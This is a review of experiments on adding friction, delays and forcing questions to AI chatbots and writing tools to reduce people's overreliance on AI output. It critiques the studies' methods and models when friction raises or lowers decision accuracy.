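Evidence from everyday use shows how much the way an answer is delivered can affect people's opinion of it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the stored one all at once.

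Many of the same texts appeared both gradually and all at once. They won 57% of the votes that weren't ties when they appeared gradually, and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial and incorrect more often.

When heavy demand slowed the chatbots down, slower answers did no better in the votes. But visitors became less likely to ask a follow-up question, by 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

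In Tan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, waiting did not reduce the number of prompts. Their participants were paid to finish their tasks, while visitors to compar:IA could leave whenever they liked. A delay may therefore do more harm in a real product than in a laboratory experiment, especially if people give up on the questions that would have exposed a mistake.

### Earning access by writing

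In *Who Thinks First?*, Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of working. They paid 398 people $30 each for a session of about an hour, in which each person wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week. Everyone had summaries of the same four sources, two favourable and two critical.

Participants then judged, without AI help, eight AI-generated passages about those sources. Four were sound, and the other four either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Participants had to say whether each passage was sound and, if not, which kind of error it contained.

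One group wrote the essay without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group used a design called Engage-to-Unlock. They began with a version of the chatbot that could ask questions and explain general principles of writing, but would not suggest arguments or write any of the essay. To unlock the ordinary chatbot, they had to write a position on the four-day week and at least one claim supporting it.

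A progress circle showed how close they were. A complete position filled half the circle and a complete supporting claim filled the other half, while an incomplete version of either filled a quarter. An AI classifier checked the draft. When Su and colleagues tested it on 30 essays with each part of the argument already labelled, it scored 91.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels.

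It is less clear how much people had to write. The paper's description of the rule includes no minimum length, but in one transcript in its appendix, the unlock came when a draft reached 200 words and met the criteria. Without a minimum length, two hasty sentences might have been enough. If everyone needed 200 words, they could not ask the chatbot to write anything until their essay was long enough to submit.

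The time-matched group also began with the restricted chatbot, but their writing didn't affect when the ordinary one became available. Each person was paired with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group and was due to get access after the same number of minutes. Their progress circle replayed that person's progress, so it could fill even if they had written nothing.

Comparing these two groups tests whether it helps to make access depend on a person's own work. It does not test work against idle waiting, because the time-matched group could write, read the sources and talk to the restricted chatbot.

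| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Evaluation time | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 20.3 minutes |
| Flawed passages spotted | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Error type correct, once spotted | 78% | 90% | 84% |
| Flawed passages spotted and error type correct | 38% | 44% | 45% |

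The figures for flawed passages spotted are calculated from the two rows below them. People who wrote without AI spent 22.6 minutes on writing and 21.0 on evaluation, about as long on each task as those with the ordinary chatbot.

### More effort at the start

Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the Engage-to-Unlock group spent almost five minutes more writing and almost five minutes less evaluating. Both groups took about 45 minutes in total. The Engage-to-Unlock group also reported more effort (5.15 out of 7, against 4.47) and copied less of their essay from the AI.

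Su and colleagues suggest that the early work helped people understand the sources better, so they needed less time to check the passages later. But people may have had a rough time limit in mind for a paid session, and hurried through the second task after a slow first one. The time-matched group is some evidence against this, since they wrote for just as long and still took about three minutes longer to evaluate the passages.

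Evaluation was faster but detection was no better, with both groups spotting about half of the flawed passages. The Engage-to-Unlock group was better at naming the type of error once they had spotted it, but they did not spot and correctly classify a significantly larger share of all flawed passages.

The reduction in copying may not be due to the delay either. The restricted chatbot, which the ordinary-chatbot group never used, refused to write any text. Of the 98 people in the Engage-to-Unlock group who unlocked the ordinary chatbot, only 46 sent it a prompt. Some of the rest may have become used to working without generated text, while others may have had little left to write.

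People did not seem to resent having to earn access. Their ratings of control, satisfaction, frustration and disruption to their writing did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary-chatbot group. This result is more encouraging than that of the meal experiment, where people found the forcing designs more complex. But people probably accept a restriction more easily when they have a chatbot to talk to than when they can only wait.

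The essays provide little evidence that people thought more deeply. Essay length did not differ significantly between the groups, and the Engage-to-Unlock group included fewer counterarguments than the ordinary-chatbot group. The rule required only a position and a claim in its favour, so it may have encouraged people to argue one side. Su and colleagues did not have the essays graded for quality.

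### What remained after matching the delay

Most of the differences from the ordinary chatbot also appeared in the time-matched group. People in that group wrote for about as long as the Engage-to-Unlock group and copied about as much from the AI, and their effort ratings did not differ significantly. Requiring people to earn access therefore made no clear difference to these outcomes.

Two clear differences remained. The Engage-to-Unlock group sent 2.3 more prompts on average and finished the evaluation 2.9 minutes sooner. They also named the type of error more often (90% against 84%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

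That last comparison includes only the flaws each group had spotted. The time-matched group spotted slightly more, and if the extra ones were harder to classify, they would have lowered its score. Across all the flawed passages, the two groups scored about the same, at 44% and 45%.

The extra prompts are hard to interpret. About 81% of the Engage-to-Unlock group's prompts went to the restricted chatbot, and Su and colleagues suggest this may indicate greater engagement. It could also mean people had to ask several times to get anything useful. In one transcript, a participant asks which working-week strategy is best, and the chatbot doesn't answer and refers them back to the sources.

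The paper's claim about efficiency also depends on the comparison group. The Engage-to-Unlock group achieved more accuracy per minute of evaluation than the ordinary chatbot group on every measure, but it outperformed the time-matched group only in classifying errors that participants had already spotted.

### How well the control worked

Su and colleagues randomly assigned people to the other three groups, then recruited new people for the time-matched group and used the recorded unlock times for them. The groups had similar ages and backgrounds, but they could have differed in other ways, such as interest in the task. This could matter for a gap as small as 2.9 minutes. Su and colleagues could have randomised all four groups together if they had taken the unlock times from a pilot study.

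In the time-matched group, 34 of the 94 people also never got the ordinary chatbot. Twelve submitted their essay before it was due to become available, eight were not meant to get it because they were paired with someone who had never unlocked it, and 14 missed out because a fault stopped the timer at 20 minutes. The other 60 got access before they submitted their essays. Su and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis, which avoids selectively removing people with long delays but makes the two groups' access less alike.

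When those 60 people got access, 38 of them had not yet written a position and a supporting claim, and 16 had written nothing. A timer is therefore a poor guide to how much someone has done. But the figure of 38 doesn't show that people do less when their work doesn't affect the wait. If both groups worked at the same pace and the pairing was random, about half of the time-matched group would be behind their partners anyway, and the proportion would be higher among these 60 because the missing unlocks were the late ones.

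The statistical corrections covered comparisons within each outcome but not across the paper's many outcomes. A few of the significant differences could therefore have arisen by chance, and the evaluation-time result (p = 0.039) is one of the less secure ones.

Even a perfect control group would not show whether Engage-to-Unlock reduces overreliance, because the chatbot's replies contained no planted errors for people to accept or reject while they wrote. Copying the chatbot's text is not a mistake if the text is right. The flawed passages came later, in a task that told people to judge whether each one was sound. People using AI at work usually get no such warning. A direct test would plant known errors in the chatbot's replies during the essay task and include a group that only waits.

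## Extra steps in chatbots and writing assistants

Designers can add a step to an AI tool before people see its answer, before they accept it, or at every turn of the conversation. Collins and colleagues tried an extra click before the answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues made people answer questions about an AI's plan before they judged its draft. Chen and Gero changed the whole exchange in six ways. Of these teams, only Ghosh and colleagues recorded whether people accepted wrong output.

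### A second click before the answer

Collins and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Everyone answered 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. They answered the first 20 without AI. For the other 40, they could press a button to see a language model's answer. After each of these 40 questions, they found out whether their own answer was right and, if they had looked at the model's answer, whether that was right.

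In the control group, pressing the button showed the model's answer immediately. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model's average score on that topic in the quiz first saw a box with both scores, for example 3 out of 10 for the model and 4 out of 10 for the user, and a question about whether they really wanted to see the prediction. They had to press a second button to continue. The paper's formula for this rule reverses the comparison, but the text and the numbers of people affected make the intended rule clear.

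The researchers deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on two topics, so that it was poor on some and very good on others.

| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 30% | About 30% | 60% | About 90% |
| People due to see the box (of 53) | 42 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| People's accuracy: control group | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| People's accuracy: friction group | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |
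| Estimate of the model's accuracy: control group | 53% | 63% | 58% | 60% |
| Estimate of the model's accuracy: friction group | 45% | 57% | 53% | 55% |

The friction group looked at the model's answer significantly less often on all four topics, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues conclude that friction can reduce overreliance and encourage people to solve problems for themselves.

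A click shows only that someone looked at an answer. Several participants said they clicked to check an answer they had already chosen, and one was simply curious: "I had to look." The researchers recorded only final answers, so they cannot tell who changed their mind after looking.

People's scores are an indirect test of the second click. The model was wrong about 70% of the time on foreign policy and mathematics, so people should have scored higher on those topics if the second click had stopped many of them from accepting its mistakes. With it, they scored six points higher on foreign policy, which could easily be chance, and one point lower on mathematics. Perhaps there was little overreliance to reduce because few people had been accepting the mistakes in the first place.

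A quiz with five questions per topic is also a crude way to find out who knows more than the model. Someone who guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so the chance of getting at least two out of five right by luck is:

1 − 0.75⁵ − (5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴) ≈ 0.37

Two correct answers out of five is a score of 40%, higher than the model's 30%. More than a third of people who knew nothing about foreign policy would therefore have qualified as better than the model. This would have done them little harm here, because the model was barely better than guessing. But a product that used such a short quiz would often put the obstacle in front of the wrong people.

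### The drop in clicks on biology

Nobody in the friction group beat the model on biology, so none of them saw the box on biology questions. The group still clicked less often on those questions than the control group did, which Collins and colleagues call a spillover effect.

People had the most to gain from the model in biology. Both groups got 67% of the questions right, while someone who always copied the model would have got about 90%. The friction group clicked less, which did not lower its score but gave people fewer chances to improve it.

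Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned of the model's low scores on some topics may have assumed it was weak on the others too, or that the comparison may have made them more confident in themselves. The friction group did rate the model 5 to 8 points lower than the control group did, and themselves 8 to 12 points higher. But the average ratings each have a standard error of 6 to 8 points, so the differences only weakly support either explanation. People may also have stopped pressing the first button because they expected the box to appear again. Testing the click without the scores, and the scores without the click, would help separate these explanations.

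Spillover makes it harder to use friction sparingly, as Buçinca and colleagues suggested doing. A box that appears on arithmetic questions could also put people off asking about biology, where the same AI is much more reliable.

People's estimates also show that they had learned little about the model. The control group estimated its accuracy at between 53% and 63% on every topic, while the real figures ranged from 30% to 90%. Even in the friction group, the average estimate for mathematics was 57%, although nearly everyone would have seen a score of about 3 out of 10 whenever they asked for an answer.

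### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI tools show users a plan before producing a long piece of work. Users can then check whether the tool has understood the request, but they may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible answer.

Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI tool's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and reorganising council meeting minutes. For each task, people saw a plan of four or six steps and a draft that followed it. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone judged the same material. Three plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

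Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. They then did whatever their group required, rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI:

- The assumptions group (45 people) chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words. They had to do this for at least one step.
- The what-if group (50 people) picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
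- A third group (59 people) answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions.
- The control group (60 people) just clicked "Proceed".

The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone gave feedback accepting work that contained an error. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The effect size was a Cramér's V of 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1), which corresponds to a gap of about 15 to 20 percentage points unless nearly everyone or nearly nobody accepted the faulty work.

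The control group fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment gives some evidence that assumption questions work better than what-if questions, but not that they work better than a plain button. According to the abstract, assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the difference may instead be due to what-if questions increasing it.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they wrongly rejected the two sound drafts, so there is no sign that assumption questions reduced overreliance by making people suspicious of all drafts.

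### Reasons for caution about the assumption questions

The significance test treats each person's three verdicts on faulty work as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Ghosh and colleagues ran a second analysis that accounts for this, using everyone's accuracy on all five tasks. As printed, it contradicts the main result by putting the assumptions group last, with 33% of verdicts correct, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group.

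The researchers may have swapped right and wrong answers in this analysis. People also appear to judge faulty work more accurately than sound work in it, the opposite of the main results. If the answers were swapped, the correct figures are 67%, 48% and 42%, which favour assumption questions. Even then, the paper reports the difference between the assumptions group and the control group as significant in one test but not in another.

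The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the questions. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups must have started at about the same size. By the end, the control group had 60 people and the assumptions group had 45, which means at least about a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. Those who stayed may have been more patient reviewers.

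Ghosh and colleagues think assumption questions suit plans because every step takes something for granted, while what-if questions require people to imagine a chain of consequences. In separate interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start. They then went back to the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the source document.

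The wording of the questions could also explain the difference. GPT-4o wrote a set of possible assumptions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. The assumptions group therefore saw extra text about the steps, which may have drawn attention to the errors. A fairer comparison would give both groups equally specific questions.

### The questions people found helpful

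Overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.39). When people rated the questions separately, they found assumption questions alone less mentally demanding than assumption and what-if questions together, but not significantly less demanding than what-if questions alone.

People who answered both the assumption questions and the what-if questions rated them significantly more helpful than people who answered only one set did. But answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. According to the abstract, users found what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant.

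The ratings also don't show that people disliked the design that worked best. The researchers interviewed 12 people who had tried the plain button and each set of questions separately. Six preferred the assumption questions, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred no questions. Those who criticised the assumption questions mostly found them redundant when the AI's reasoning was already clear.

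People in the assumptions group also typically answered questions about more than one step, although only one was required, so they do not seem to have been clicking through as fast as they could. But they could earn a bonus for writing good feedback, and people reviewing a draft at work may be in more of a hurry.

### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

Chen and Gero asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six friction designs:

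- Long prompts: people had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as the prompt.
- Draft first: after sending a prompt, people had to write a tentative answer of their own. The chatbot then commented on it and added ideas.
- Held keys: the reply was blurred unless people held down 1, 2, 9 and 0 at the same time, which took both hands.
- Timed view: people moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds, after which it disappeared until they moved the slider again. They could not copy the text.
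- One sentence: the chatbot gave only one sentence per turn.
- Questions only: the chatbot never answered, and instead asked questions that challenged the user's thinking.

Chen and Gero also considered shaking the text and capitalising letters at random, but dropped these ideas because they made the replies too hard to read.

After each paragraph, people rated their workload and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. After finishing all eight, they did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory and then tried to reproduce what they had written. Two researchers scored the attempts from 0 (nothing recalled) to 1 (everything recalled).

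| | Minutes per paragraph | Workload compared with ordinary chatbot | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.2 | – | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| No AI | 4.5 | +3.4 | 4.7 | 0.88 |
| Long prompts | 6.6 | +5.7 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| Draft first | 5.2–5.4 | +2.1 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Held keys | 5.2–5.4 | +4.6 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| Timed view | 5.2–5.4 | +5.7 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| One sentence | 5.2–5.4 | +4.6 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
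| Questions only | 6.1 | +5.6 | 4.3 | 0.78 |

Most of these averages are approximate, calculated by adding the reported differences to the ordinary chatbot's score. All six designs significantly increased time, workload and ownership, and all except the draft-first design significantly improved recall.

On average, people took longer with every friction design than they did writing without AI, and five of the six designs felt like more work. They also remembered less of what they wrote and felt less ownership of it. For a paragraph this short, someone who cares about remembering their own argument would do better to write without AI. The result might change for a longer task or one that needs outside facts, which Chen and Gero deliberately avoided.

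Extra time may explain some of the better recall, but probably not all of it. Recall was much lower with the draft-first design than with the timed view (0.45 against 0.67), although people spent about as long on both. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose after writing their own tentative answer. Asking for a first answer may therefore be less effective in writing tasks than in yes-or-no decisions, because the user can contribute an idea and then stop paying attention to the text.

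An easier memory test gave similar results. People saw four options, including a paraphrase, and had to pick the sentence they had written. Judging from the averages, 15 of the 24 chose correctly with the ordinary chatbot, all 24 with the one-sentence design, and 23 with the questions-only design. Neither of the last two designs supplied a full paragraph to copy. The other four designs did not significantly improve recognition.

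### Ownership and frustration

Of all the chatbots in the experiment, the questions-only design made people feel most like the author, but it also frustrated them significantly more than the ordinary chatbot did. If the experiment had measured only frustration, the design would have looked like a failure.

A higher ownership rating doesn't show that a design is good. When Chen and Gero asked what ownership meant, 17 of the 24 participants said that it depended on how much of the work was theirs. By that definition, making a chatbot less useful will usually increase ownership. One participant said of the timed view, "I just wrote it myself." Chen and Gero didn't ask whether people would accept a slower chatbot in return for feeling more like the author.

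Long prompts and the timed view frustrated people most, and the draft-first design frustrated them least. People disliked effort that seemed to gain them nothing. One person objected to writing 100 words and receiving 50. Another already knew what they wanted to argue and needed supporting evidence, so the questions-only chatbot kept returning them to a stage they had finished. Many participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. Engage-to-Unlock, which eventually gave people an ordinary chatbot, did not significantly increase frustration.

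Some participants found ways around the obstacles. The long-prompt design checked for repeated text, but one person still reached the minimum length by adding strings of letters such as "a a a" and "b b b". Another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. Prompt length would therefore overstate how much effort either of them made.

Other adaptations kept people involved in the writing. People sent an average of 6.0 prompts with the one-sentence design and 2.1 with the ordinary chatbot. One person asked in turn for a thesis, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples, and then had to assemble the paragraph from these parts. When replies were hard to keep on screen, people asked for shorter ones.

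As with Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot's replies contained no planted errors, so the experiment did not test overreliance. People who build an argument sentence by sentence may be more likely to notice a false claim, but they can also remember a paragraph without having checked it.

A writing tool could also make people aware of how much they are borrowing without interrupting them. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, found that people who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. They then built an editor that shows this similarity while people write. Only four people tried it. Their comments suggest it made them more aware of what they were reusing, but the group was too small to show whether the editor changes how people write.

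### AI tools in everyday use

All three experiments used single paid sessions of about an hour or less. Ghosh and colleagues call for tests in real workplaces, where time pressure could change how much effort people put into checking. Chen and Gero suggest following people for days or weeks to see when they choose to turn friction on.

Existing products mostly make it easy to accept suggestions. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), commercial chatbots list suggested revisions to a text and ask once whether to accept them. The paper examines whether students are less likely to adopt suggestions uncritically if they have to justify their choices in writing.

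The familiar notice that AI can make mistakes suggests no action. Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) rated such phrases poorly and preferred specific advice such as "double-check for accuracy". But the survey measured opinions of the wording, and a phrase people like may not lead them to check anything. The paper also suggests that regular users do not need the same notice with every prompt.

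Since July 2025, ChatGPT has offered Study Mode, an optional form of friction that takes users through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer. Comparing people who use it with people who don't would be a poor measure of its effect, because those who turn it on probably already want to do more of the work themselves. OpenAI would learn more by randomly offering it to some users and comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't.

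Companies can run trials of this kind. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The experiment tested a generative AI tool, not friction, and found that using the tool changed how agents dealt with customers even after the AI-assisted part of the conversation. To test friction, a company could give every agent the tool and require a randomly chosen half to edit or approve each suggestion before sending it. It could then measure how many wrong answers reached customers, how many good suggestions agents rejected, and how long customers waited.

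The French website compar:IA has already randomised how answers appear to real visitors, but it did not require them to do any extra thinking. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) instead asked students to write a short reflection either before or after receiving an AI-generated hint on a programming assignment. Some used it to identify exactly where they were stuck, such as finding a pattern that would pick out usernames in a column of data. The study measured how satisfied students were with the hints, whether they succeeded immediately afterwards, and how often they left the reflection blank. The last measure matters for any tool that cannot force people to complete the extra step.

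## Where sharing a post and accepting AI output differ

Designers of chatbot friction often borrow from social media. Chen and Gero collected 73 earlier designs, including obstacles for social media feeds and distracting apps, and then developed six of their own. But evidence that an obstacle works in a feed may not apply to a chatbot.

Jessica Hullman (2022), a computer scientist, argued for treating the two together in a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*. She grouped sharing misinformation with taking AI advice and making computer security decisions. In all three, people often act automatically, and making them stop and think seems to improve their decisions.

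Such findings first disappointed her, because a problem looks trivial if interrupting people is enough to solve it. She thought this reaction unfair, since misinformation and misplaced trust in AI are hard problems for society, but she still had some reservations. People can be thoughtless for different reasons, and a general lesson about stopping to think hides those differences. She also suspects that the harder problems involve people who reason deliberately but are misled by their beliefs. Someone who has long been convinced that a vaccine is dangerous may share a false story about it however long they pause.

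A comment under the post, apparently by Hullman, suggests using the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline for how much attention alone explains. If a new way of explaining AI advice cut overreliance by 12 percentage points and a simple interruption cut it by 10, most of the explanation's benefit might come from making people pay attention.

This is a useful test, but researchers need to measure the baseline on the same task. The effect of a pause on sharing headlines can't show how much attention would help a doctor. Many forcing functions also do more than draw attention. For example, deciding before seeing the AI's answer gives people their own answer to compare with it, so the effect could overstate what attention does alone.

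### When someone declines

The woman with the flattering headline has nothing left to do once she decides not to repost it, but the man who rejects his app's suggestion still has to decide what to eat.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes for someone who has an answer and then sees conflicting advice from an AI. They can rightly keep their answer, wrongly abandon it, rightly adopt the AI's answer or wrongly refuse it. The list omits cases where the person and the AI are both wrong, which matter when a question has many possible answers. In the meal experiment, about half of the answers would probably still have been wrong if everyone had ignored the AI's mistaken suggestions.

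The sharing experiments support the claim that an interruption can stop people from acting automatically. They don't show that people would then do something better, because not sharing a false story is already the result the researchers want.

This difference matters less when people don't need the AI's help. A writer who ignores an autocomplete suggestion only has to type a few more characters. Declining to share can also do harm, such as when someone hesitates over a true flood warning and never passes it on.

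### Who pays for a mistake

A false post mostly harms the people who believe it, while the person who shared it may get likes. The sharer therefore has little selfish reason to think about accuracy, and a reminder can bring it back to mind. The man with the dinner app, however, has to eat the meal himself, so he already wants the right answer. Reminding him that accuracy matters should help less than showing him what the app overlooked.

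But having more to lose doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures made of blocks. They judged the same 40 pictures twice, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening, and could lose some or all of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. In the end, everyone received £4.50.

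When given AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision but accepted more wrong advice and was no more accurate. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In Johnson's study, when the stakes were low, taking longer by one standard deviation roughly tripled the odds that a participant would keep a right answer against wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). High stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so extra time stopped helping but doesn't appear to have done harm. According to the abstract, participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer, which is a stronger claim than the published estimates support.

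The study was small. People also chose how long to think, so the difficulty of the pictures may explain part of the pattern. The two groups rated the diagnoses as about equally important, so the difference in stakes may not have felt very real to them.

People who use AI at work often make decisions about someone else. If a loan officer follows a bad recommendation, the applicant may be denied a loan they could have repaid. The loan officer is more like someone sharing a post in that the choice affects other people, so a reminder about the applicant's interests might help. The sharing experiments make this plausible but don't test it.

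### How often the content is right

Half of Fazio's headlines were false. The simulated AI in the meal experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, while the veterinary radiologists' AI was wrong about only 6% of findings. The same friction could help with one of these AI systems and do harm with the other.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *w* be the gain in accuracy from friction when the AI is wrong, and *r* the loss when it is right. Then:

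change in accuracy = (1 − p)w − pr

In the meal experiment, the share of correct decisions rose from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, so *w* was 0.19. When the AI was right, the share fell from an estimated 72% to 67%, so *r* was roughly 0.05. The table applies these values to AI systems of different accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers gained per 1,000 decisions | Right answers lost | Net change |
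|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 25 | +70 |
| 75% | 48 | 38 | +10 |
| 79% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 19 | 45 | −26 |
| 95% | 10 | 48 | −38 |

Friction leaves accuracy unchanged when *p*, the share of AI outputs that are right, equals *w* / (*w* + *r*), which is 0.19 / 0.24, or about 79%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, friction would reduce accuracy by about four percentage points.

Only the 75% row describes the experiment. The other rows are extrapolations, and the inputs are rough. If the true difference in overall accuracy between the forcing and explanation designs were one standard error higher or lower, the break-even point could range from about 68% to 94%.

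*w* and *r* would also change with *p*. As an AI improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot, which would lower *w*. But people may also learn to reject fewer of its suggestions, which would lower *r*. If *r* fell to 0.01, friction would break even for an AI that is 95% accurate.

A system's *p* can also change with its inputs. Johnson's image model was 90% accurate on pictures like those in its training data, but 69% accurate when the creatures' positions varied more. With the values from the meal experiment, the same friction would lower decision accuracy by about three percentage points in the first case and raise it by about two in the second.

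Mistakes can also differ in how much harm they do. Accepting a tenfold overdose is worse than rejecting a correct dose and choosing one that is slightly too low. If a mistake made when the AI is wrong does *c* times as much harm as one made when it is right, the break-even point becomes *cw* / (*cw* + *r*). If *c* is 5, friction is worth using until the AI is 95% accurate. This difference in harm is the best reason to consider friction even with a very accurate AI.

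The time people lose to friction is a reason against adding it. At 75% accuracy, friction adds about one right answer per 100 decisions. If the friction is a 30-second wait, people wait about 50 minutes in total for each additional right answer.

The formula also shows why friction looks safer for sharing. Fazio's request left people just as willing to share true headlines, so *r* was about zero. Friction that doesn't reduce the sharing of true content helps no matter how rare false content is. That result doesn't carry over to AI advice, and it may not hold on a real platform, where a small loss on true posts can add up because there are so many of them.

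Facebook's warning reduced views of flagged posts by 5.25% and views of all posts by 0.44%. If flagged posts made up 1% of views, about seven of every eight lost views would have been of unflagged posts. Facebook may be able to accept this because missing an ordinary post does a reader little harm, but a hospital could not so easily accept losing correct diagnoses.

A company that knows how accurate its AI is may be able to help people without slowing them down, by telling them that accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with AI advice. Without information about the AI's accuracy, people with a weaker AI did worse after seeing its advice than they had alone. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided these losses. But people can't tell from an AI's average accuracy which piece of advice is wrong.

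### Errors people cannot see

If people have no way of noticing an AI's mistake, *w* is zero and only the loss remains.

Accuracy prompts worked best on headlines that already looked wrong. A pause before accepting AI output probably also helps people catch glaring mistakes much more than subtle ones. People can often recognise false news, but that doesn't show they can recognise an AI's mistakes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that language models present invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. They also argue that a more capable AI's mistakes are harder to detect because its output is more convincing.

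Forcing people to think has failed in at least one difficult professional task. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People can't see a patient's future behaviour by looking more closely, the way they could spot an overlooked bowl of rice.

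Experts can also miss mistakes that are easy to check for. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have revealed that they didn't exist, but thinking harder about their names probably wouldn't have.

Friction could therefore still help if it sends people to the evidence instead of asking them to reflect. A legal research tool could require a lawyer to open each case before citing it. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A required check will probably work best under the same condition.

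Some requests to AI, such as those for career or relationship advice, have no clearly right answer, so nobody can calculate *p*, *w* or *r*. Ibrahim and colleagues propose an outcome-based measure, under which someone overrelies if they follow the AI and don't achieve what they wanted. This gives researchers something to measure, but it would also count a person as overrelying if they followed sound advice and were unlucky.

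### Whether less use is a success

The Danish teenagers whose apps made them wait spent 36% less time on social media, which was largely the aim of the trial. But if use of an AI assistant fell by the same amount, people might have stopped asking pointless questions, or they might have given up on help they needed.

When choosing their designs, Chen and Gero considered withholding the chatbot's replies for a long time, an idea inspired by Forest, an app in which a virtual tree must finish growing before a focus session ends. They decided against it because a long lockout suits an app that people want to leave, whereas they wanted to change how people used the chatbot, not discourage its use. Chatbot conversations also consist of many short exchanges, so a long wait before each reply seemed disproportionate and could feel like a punishment.

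Even Chen and Gero's milder restrictions sometimes distracted participants from writing. When replies disappeared after 15 seconds or required holding down four keys, one participant became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". They caution that asking for less help is not the same as engaging more deeply.

Removing the AI would eliminate overreliance, but in the meal experiment it would also have lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with the explanation designs.

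*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance, including people accepting a larger share of the AI's suggestions than are correct. By a rough calculation, participants in the meal experiment accepted about 70% of the AI's choices of ingredient to remove with the explanation designs and 62% with the forcing designs. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy of 75%, so this test would not have revealed a problem, even though people with explanations followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. About half of the additional suggestions that people rejected with the forcing designs were correct.

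How often people accept advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They can be right every time if they reject only incorrect suggestions, but they will be right only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones.

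*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss. One comes from following an AI too often or too rarely, and the other comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Research on sharing can help with the second, because sharing discernment measures a similar ability to tell good from bad, whereas a fall in sharing or in AI use does not.

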